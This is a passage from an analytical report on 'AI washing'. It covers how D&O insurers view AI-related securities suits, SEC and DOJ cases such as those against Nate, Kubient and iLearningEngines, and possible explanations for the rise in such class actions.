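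### What insurers make of it

Companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance to help pay defense and settlement costs in suits like these, so insurers have a financial reason to determine whether AI makes the suits more expensive.

Orr and Wright, whose employer arranges such policies, conclude that AI-related suits have so far largely followed the pattern of other securities suits, and that if anything their settlements have been somewhat smaller once the largest, TuSimple's, is excluded. That comparison is unfair because it leaves the largest settlements in the average for all suits. The medians of $11.5 million and about $12 million support their main conclusion better, though seven settlements are too few to establish it.

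In a 2025 survey by the insurer Inigo, cited in Law360, nearly three-quarters of lawyers who defend these cases expected the rise in AI-related suits to continue. More suits could raise insurers' total costs even if each one costs no more than usual.

Orr and Wright expect most D&O policies to cover claims alleging AI washing, subject to their terms. AI-specific exclusions are rare, though some policies for private companies have them. Insurers may ask more questions at renewal about how a company uses AI, what it tells investors and whether its board supervises the work.

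Older exclusions could cause more trouble. D&O policies often exclude claims over bodily injury, privacy violations or professional services, which other insurance is supposed to cover. An AI failure can lead to one of these and also lower the share price, as the Cruise crash did. Orr and Wright advise companies to check that such exclusions make an exception for securities claims. Otherwise, an insurer might refuse to pay for a shareholder suit because it arose from a pedestrian's injury.

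Insurance cover for a company's head of AI may depend on whether that person counts as an "officer". Public companies' directors' and officers' policies often cover other employees only for securities claims, or only when someone sues them alongside a director or officer. A head of AI who isn't an officer but speaks to investors would probably have cover in a securities class action, but might not in a government investigation.

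## Government cases and studies of what companies say about AI

Investors' lawyers usually accuse a company of exaggerating its AI before they have seen any of its internal records. Government investigators can read those records first, so their cases are better evidence of whether companies exaggerate. Examples include a shopping app whose AI allegedly did almost nothing. But most of the companies in these cases were small start-ups without listed shares, and most of the statements date from before 2025, so the cases can't show that more exaggeration caused the rise in class actions in 2026.

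### What a government case can prove

The SEC's staff can demand emails, bank records and sworn testimony before deciding whether to sue, and federal prosecutors can do the same through a grand jury. Both also drop many investigations. In fiscal 2025 the SEC closed 1,095 matters without action and brought 456 cases, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Some of the closures probably reflect new priorities rather than weak evidence. Still, officials who had the power to see a company's documents decided that the cases they filed were worth bringing, a review that private complaints don't go through.

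How much a case establishes depends on how far it has gone. An indictment is an accusation, and it means that a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecutors' side, found probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime. In a settlement with the SEC, the defendant usually accepts a penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. Under a 1972 policy, settling defendants also promised not to deny the allegations in public. The SEC rescinded that policy on May 18, 2026 and said it would not enforce such promises in existing settlements. A guilty plea or conviction establishes much more, but only about the offense charged.

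The SEC also has less to prove than investors do. It doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money because of it, and for some violations it only has to show negligence. A company might therefore settle with the SEC over statements that could not support a private claim under Section 10(b).

| Company | Alleged overstatement | Outcome or stage | Listed shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
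| Delphia | Its use of AI to pick investments | SEC settlement, March 2024 | No |
| Global Predictions | Its AI forecasts | SEC settlement, March 2024 | No |
| Kubient | What its AI had achieved | Former chief executive pleaded guilty | Yes |
| Presto Automation | Its AI product | SEC settlement, early 2025 | Formerly |
| Nate | How much of the work its AI did | Founder indicted, April 2025 | No |
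| iLearningEngines | Its customers and revenue | Two former executives indicted, April 2026 | Until its collapse |
| GenesisAI | Its expected revenue, value and demand | SEC settlement, August 2026 | No |

### The first AI-washing cases

The SEC announced its first two AI-washing cases on March 18, 2024, both against investment advisers. Delphia, based in Toronto, said it used AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", as Fortune (2024) reported. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found these claims false and faulted both firms for lacking procedures to catch such statements. Without admitting the findings, Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

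Both cases concerned clients choosing an investment adviser, not shareholders, and the SEC relied on a law about investment advisers. CRA suggests that the cases may still have prompted private plaintiffs to look harder at what public companies said about AI. CRA's count of AI-related suits more than doubled in 2024, which is consistent with that explanation, but AI was also moving share prices more that year, which would have attracted lawyers anyway. If the SEC's example was the cause, suits over exaggerated capabilities should have risen more than suits over demand for AI products, and most of that rise should have come after March. Outsiders can't check this because CRA doesn't publish its categories by year.

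The SEC's next cases were mostly against very small companies. According to the SEC, as described in a note by the law firm BCLP, Destiny Robotics raised $141,000 from investors for what it called the world's first humanoid AI robot assistant for the home, but had no realistic prospect of delivering it as described. Global Relay's *SEC and SDNY signal eyes on AI-washing fraud* reported that in June 2024 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Ilit Raz, founder of Joonko, an AI recruitment start-up that had gone bankrupt. An SEC official described one of these AI cases as "old school fraud using new school buzzwords".

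Kubient is closer to the companies in the class actions because it had sold shares to the public. It marketed KAI, software meant to detect when programs, not people, were viewing online ads. Its offering documents said that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more ad fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that KAI had analyzed no actual data. In a parallel criminal case, the former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. In announcing the sentence, prosecutors described an "accounting fraud scheme", so his plea may not cover everything the SEC alleged about KAI. Even so, the case is some of the strongest evidence that a listed company invented results for its AI.

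In early 2025 the SEC also settled with Presto Automation, a company formerly listed on Nasdaq, over its statements about an AI product. Mayme Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, describes 2025 as a transition year, when the SEC kept treating AI washing as a classic enforcement target and its staff questioned companies about their AI disclosures. Such questions can lead a company to correct a vague claim without a public accusation of fraud, so they don't appear in counts of enforcement cases.

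### A shopping app and its call centers

The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, is a clear example of alleged AI washing. Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI completed online purchases "without human intervention". He claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. Prosecutors say the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in the Philippines, and later Romania, placed the orders by hand.

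Prosecutors also describe evidence that investors' lawyers could hardly have found on their own. Nate had an internal dashboard that showed its automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and had staff prioritize investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly for them. If prosecutors can prove this, they won't need to argue about the meaning of "AI", because the dashboard would contradict his claim and the restrictions would suggest he knew it was false.

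The Department of Justice announced Saniger's indictment in April 2025 (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*), and the SEC sued him at the same time. Saniger pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026, both cases were at an early stage, and a status conference in the criminal case was set for November 5. Quinn Emanuel calls the prosecution the first AI-disclosure case on its way to trial, so it could produce the first verdict on such claims.

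Nate was a private company, so its case never entered the class action counts. The main limit of the government evidence is that start-up cases like this one don't show whether exaggeration is more or less common among listed companies. A founder who pitches to a few dozen venture capitalists can get away with claims that analysts, short sellers and customers might challenge at a listed company. But a listed company has far more investors to mislead, and its executives may want to support the share price.

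Companies were exaggerating their technology long before the AI boom. Quinn Emanuel compares these cases with those against Theranos, whose blood-testing machine could run only a limited number of tests, and the truck maker Nikola, which filmed a prototype rolling downhill as if it were driving. If a fixed share of founders lie about whatever excites investors, AI cases will increase during an AI boom even though founders are no less honest than before.

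### The SEC brings fewer cases

The SEC has been bringing fewer cases. The 456 in fiscal 2025 were the fewest in about 20 years, and the agency announced 122 in the first half of 2026, down from 146 a year earlier. Cases against public companies fell especially sharply, to about 80% below the historical average in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to *Securities Enforcement in Transition* (2026), a summary of a securities conference by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. Because the SEC's priorities change, a rise in its cases would be weak evidence that fraud is growing.

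David Woodcock became the SEC's director of enforcement in May 2026 and promised to go "back to basics", with a focus on fraud in fundraising, accounting and disclosure. Gibson Dunn, where he had been a partner, expects more cases in the second half of the year. In October the enforcement director said that SEC lawyers were looking for at least two kinds of AI fraud, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. One is the use of AI to deceive people on social media, which is not AI washing. The other is a company's failure to properly disclose its use of AI, which could mean exaggerating that use or hiding it. Investors have rarely sued companies for hiding it.

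The SEC's August 2026 settlement with GenesisAI, a start-up that ran a marketplace for AI products, shows how modest these cases can be. The company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors between 2019 and 2024. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed as many as 25 "partnerships" and a waiting list of customers. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the partnerships were not enforceable, the waiting list did not exist, and the marketplace was never commercially viable. But the SEC alleged only negligence, which is not enough for a private suit under Section 10(b). The founder agreed to give up $50,000 plus interest and pay a $50,000 penalty, without admitting the allegations.

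In other cases, AI is little more than a word in a name or sales pitch. In 2026 the SEC won default judgments against two purported investment advisers, AI Investment Education Foundation (2026) and AI Financial Education Foundation (2026), over misstatements in forms they had filed with the agency. A default judgment normally means that the defendant didn't respond, so the claims weren't contested. In a May 2026 case, the SEC alleged that a Texas man raised $12.3 million partly by promising to trade cryptocurrency with AI bots. He also allegedly promised guaranteed profits and spent at least $6.2 million of the money on himself.

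The founder of SKAEL, an AI start-up, faces charges over its revenue and sales figures, according to the Department of Justice's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*. Counts of government AI cases, like counts of private suits, therefore need to distinguish cases about AI claims from cases about other statements by AI companies.

### iLearningEngines

The largest government AI case of 2026 involved iLearningEngines, a Maryland company that sold training and automation software to businesses. The case began with a suit that investors lost. The company described itself as a "learning as a service platform" until 2020, when it began calling the platform AI-powered. In April 2024 it joined Nasdaq under the ticker AILE by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company formed to buy a private business. It reported 2023 revenue of about $421 million, more than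 1,000 business customers and about 4.4 million licensed users.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | iLearningEngines lists on Nasdaq |
| August 29, 2024 | The short seller Hindenburg Research calls its revenue "largely fake", and the shares fall by more than half |
| October 7, 2024 | An investor files a class action |
| December 2024 | The company files for bankruptcy |
| March 20, 2026 | A judge dismisses the investors' suit |
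| April 17, 2026 | Prosecutors unseal an indictment of two former executives |

The original class period in the iLearningEngines case ran from April 22 to August 28, 2024, according to Bragar Eagel & Squire (2024), a law firm that represents investors. After Hindenburg's report, the company started an internal investigation, put some executives on leave and warned investors not to rely on its recent accounts. CRA calculates that the company had lost 99% of its peak value of $2.4 billion by the end of the class period. The company's bankruptcy later became a liquidation, with more than $50 million in unpaid liabilities.

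The investors' case centered on Experion, which iLearningEngines called a "technology partner". They alleged that the two companies used round-trip transactions, in which one company sends money to another and gets it back as apparent revenue. In March 2026 Judge Deborah Chasanow dismissed the suit with prejudice, which means that the investors can't try again with a new complaint. Cole Schotz's *AI Biz Brass, Accounting Firm Shake ‘Fake Revenue’ Suit*, a news report reprinted by lawyers for one of the defendants, sets out her main reasons:

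- The investors assumed, without adequate explanation, that the transactions had no economic substance.
- They showed a "considerable overlap in personnel" between iLearningEngines and Experion, but not that one company controlled or significantly influenced the other.
- It wasn't enough to say that senior executives must have known how the payments worked.
- Hindenburg's report did not count as a corrective disclosure, partly because its authors disclaimed responsibility for its accuracy.
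- The investors could not trace their shares to the registration statements they were challenging.

Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Marcum, AI Platform’s Leaders Stop Investor Revenue Suit* (2026) adds that the judge considered the information in Hindenburg's report already public. Other companies targeted by short sellers may want to use that argument. It is rather hard to reconcile with a share price fall of more than 50% in one day, unless traders had overlooked the information or took Hindenburg's opinion seriously.

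The investors had also asked the judge to partly lift the halt on discovery so they could get documents. She refused, according to Paul Hastings (2026), which represented some of the directors. On March 27, Miller & Chevalier (2026) announced that its client Harish Chidambaran, the company's founder and former chief executive, had won dismissal of every claim against him.

Three weeks later, prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a 10-count indictment of Chidambaran and the former finance chief, Farhan Naqvi. They allege that the pair fabricated "virtually all" of the company's customer relationships and revenue, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The charges include securities fraud, wire fraud and running a continuing financial crimes enterprise.

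Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes how the scheme at iLearningEngines allegedly worked. Companies belonging to employees, friends and relatives posed as customers and signed sham contracts. iLearningEngines sent them money from its investors and lenders, and they sent it back as payment for software. Prosecutors say this produced at least 90% of the reported revenue. If so, at least $379 million of the $421 million reported for 2023 was fake. Prosecutors also say that after Hindenburg's report, the executives or their associates gave a lender a false contract confirmation and arranged more of these circular payments.

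These allegations don't necessarily contradict Judge Chasanow's ruling, which addressed whether the investors' complaint contained enough detail. The grand jury decided whether the prosecutors' evidence was enough for criminal charges. The investors had sources such as public filings and a short seller's report, while the prosecutors could trace money through bank accounts. The investors also focused on one partner, whereas the prosecutors describe many fake customers.

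If a jury convicts the two men, investors' lawyers who say that the 1995 Act can end suits over real frauds will have a strong example. An acquittal would make the dismissal look better justified. Either way, the filing databases will still list the investors' suit as dismissed, and anyone who used dismissals to estimate how many accusations were false would count this one as false.

Another investor, Matthew Whitfield, had sued separately in January 2025. He dropped his case on April 2, 2026, 15 days before the indictment became public, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Company Investor Drops Revenue Accounting Suit* (2026). He did so without prejudice, so he could in principle sue again and quote the indictment.

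Prosecutors presented the case as one about AI, saying in their press release that the executives had exploited excitement over the AI boom and that "the truly artificial part" of their story was the customers and revenue. But Debevoise points out that the charged conduct did not itself concern AI. The company could have invented its customers however good or bad its software was. According to CRA, the investors did accuse iLearningEngines of misleading them about its AI credentials, but a conviction on the fake revenue would not prove that accusation. Excitement about AI may have made the company's reported growth easier to believe. That would explain why a fraud like this appeared at an AI company, but it would not show whether companies exaggerate their AI.

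### Measuring exaggeration directly

Court cases cover only companies that someone chose to accuse. To find out whether exaggeration is becoming more common, researchers would have to compare what many companies say about AI with what they do, including companies that nobody has sued.

The first half of that comparison is fairly easy, but counting the companies that mention AI, as Milev and Flores do, is not enough, because a company can mention AI without claiming to use it. A bank might warn, for example, that criminals may use AI to impersonate its customers. A better measure would count checkable claims, such as "our AI approves 80% of loans without human review", and leave out warnings and general remarks about the future.

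Finding out what companies actually do is harder, and each of the obvious measures has a weakness:

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs for AI specialists | Whether a company employs people who can build AI | A company that buys good AI from a supplier needs few specialists |
| AI patents | Whether it has invented something | Patents take years, and many companies keep their methods secret |
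| Spending on AI | How seriously it is investing | Companies rarely report AI spending separately, and money spent is not a working product |
| Product tests | What the AI can do | Tests are expensive, and outsiders can't see how much work people do behind the scenes |

The Nate case shows how judging a company's AI claims by its AI staff, patents and software spending could mislead. A start-up with $40 million can hire some engineers, file a patent and spend heavily on software while contractors place every order by hand. Even a test of the app might have missed the problem, since investors who tried it allegedly got special treatment. Conversely, a retailer that buys an excellent forecasting system and describes it accurately would appear to be exaggerating, because it has no AI staff or patents of its own.

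These errors matter less when researchers compare the same companies over time. If those companies' AI claims grew much faster than their AI hiring, exaggeration could explain the gap, but so could cheap, ready-made AI models. A company that needed 20 specialists to build a customer service system in 2021 may need only a subscription in 2026. Researchers would need to separate companies that say they built their own AI from those that say they use a supplier's. A company with no AI specialists on its payroll deserves more suspicion if it claims to have "proprietary" AI than if it claims to have adopted a supplier's model.

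None of the main filing studies attempts this, because they count only accusations.

### Four explanations for the rise

The number of AI-related suits could have risen because companies exaggerate more, because they make more statements about AI, because their share prices fall further, or because a few law firms have decided to bring more of these cases. These causes can work together, since lawyers need a statement about AI to challenge, and few would sue unless the exaggeration had cost shareholders money.

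The idea that companies are exaggerating more about AI has the least direct evidence. Government cases confirm that exaggeration happens, but they come too late to show a recent trend. The SEC charged GenesisAI 20 months after its last alleged misstatement, and prosecutors charged Saniger almost three years after a news article questioned Nate's use of AI. False statements from 2026 may not lead to government cases until 2028 or later.

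The timing of private suits also suggests that exaggeration is not the main cause of the latest jump. According to Cornerstone Research, AI-related suits fell by two-thirds in late 2025 and then rebounded. Executives' honesty is unlikely to have changed that sharply over six months. Suits also lag behind the statements they challenge, often by a year or more, which should smooth out the effect of any changes in honesty. Several of the 2026 suits concern the financing and construction of data centers rather than exaggerated AI capabilities.

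The number of companies that exaggerate their AI claims can rise even if the share that do so stays the same. The number of large companies mentioning AI rose from about 140 in 2021 to 380 in 2025. If 10% of them exaggerated in both years, the number exaggerating would have risen from about 14 to 38.

The rise in the number of large companies mentioning AI easily accounts for the growth in suits through 2025, since it was faster than the growth in suits. It can explain less from now on, because 76% of the index already mentions AI and the number can rise by only about another third. If suits rose in proportion from the 16 that Cornerstone Research counted in 2025, they would reach about 21. A total well above that for 2026 would need another explanation, such as more AI claims per company or more AI companies outside the index.

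There is little sign yet that defendants increasingly come from outside the technology industry, as they should if AI claims were spreading through the economy and drawing suits. Information technology companies account for 38 of the 87 suits in CRA's sample since 2021 (44%) and seven of Cornerstone Research's 15 in the first half of 2026 (47%). The two firms define the industry differently, which could hide small changes, but a large shift should show up.

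Cornerstone Research reports that the typical share-price fall at the end of the class period has grown every year since 2022, and a larger fall makes a suit more profitable for the lawyers. But this figure covers only companies that investors sued, so it would also rise if lawyers began to ignore smaller falls, even if share prices in general were no more volatile.

Larger price falls across the market should also have raised the number of suits unrelated to AI. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, those suits rose from 102 to 106, or 4%, while AI-related suits rose from 12 to 15, or 25%. So if price falls explain the faster growth in AI-related suits, they must have been concentrated among AI companies. That is plausible, because investors had priced many of these companies for very fast growth. But with only three more AI-related suits, the difference in growth rates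 could easily be due to chance.

Four law firms filed 12 of the 15 AI-related suits (80%) in the first half of 2026. Glancy Prongay Wolke & Rotter and Pomerantz filed four each, and the Rosen Law Firm and Levi & Korsinsky filed two each.

The strength of this evidence depends on what share of all securities suits the same firms file. If Glancy and Pomerantz normally bring 40% of them, they would bring at least eight of any 15 about 21% of the time by chance. If they normally bring 20%, the chance is below 1%. Cornerstone Research ties each case to the first complaint it can identify, so the figures may also reflect how quickly the two firms file more than their interest in AI cases. Several firms often want to sue over the same price fall, and if Pomerantz had stayed out, a rival might have filed the same case a few days later. Subtracting the two firms' eight suits therefore doesn't show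 how many there would have been without them.

The SEC's retreat is a weak explanation for the AI suits, although it may have encouraged these firms to bring securities suits in general. Law360 describes a "substitution effect", in which private plaintiffs investigate and sue without waiting for the government to act. But the SEC had brought very few AI-washing cases against listed companies even before its retreat, so private plaintiffs had little to replace. AI-related suits also dropped sharply in late 2025, when the SEC was already bringing fewer cases.

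Researchers could best separate the four explanations by following every listed company, sued or not. For each quarter, they would record the company's checkable AI claims, any sharp fall in its share price and whether a law firm sued it. They could then calculate how often companies that had made AI claims and suffered a sharp fall were sued.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 companies made AI claims in 2025, the shares of 40 of them fell sharply, and investors sued 16 of those 40. In 2026, 500 companies made them, 60 had sharp falls, and investors sued 24. Suits rose by half, but in both years investors sued 40% of the companies whose shares fell sharply, so more claims and more price falls would explain the entire rise. If investors had sued 30 of the 60 instead, the rate would be 50%, and something about the lawyers or the companies' statements must have changed.

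Comparing complaints from different law firms would help to identify which explanation is right. If only one or two firms had become more likely to sue, their business strategy would be the obvious explanation. If most firms had, researchers could check whether companies' claims had become less consistent with their hiring and products. They could also check whether judges let more of the new suits proceed, but that will take years.
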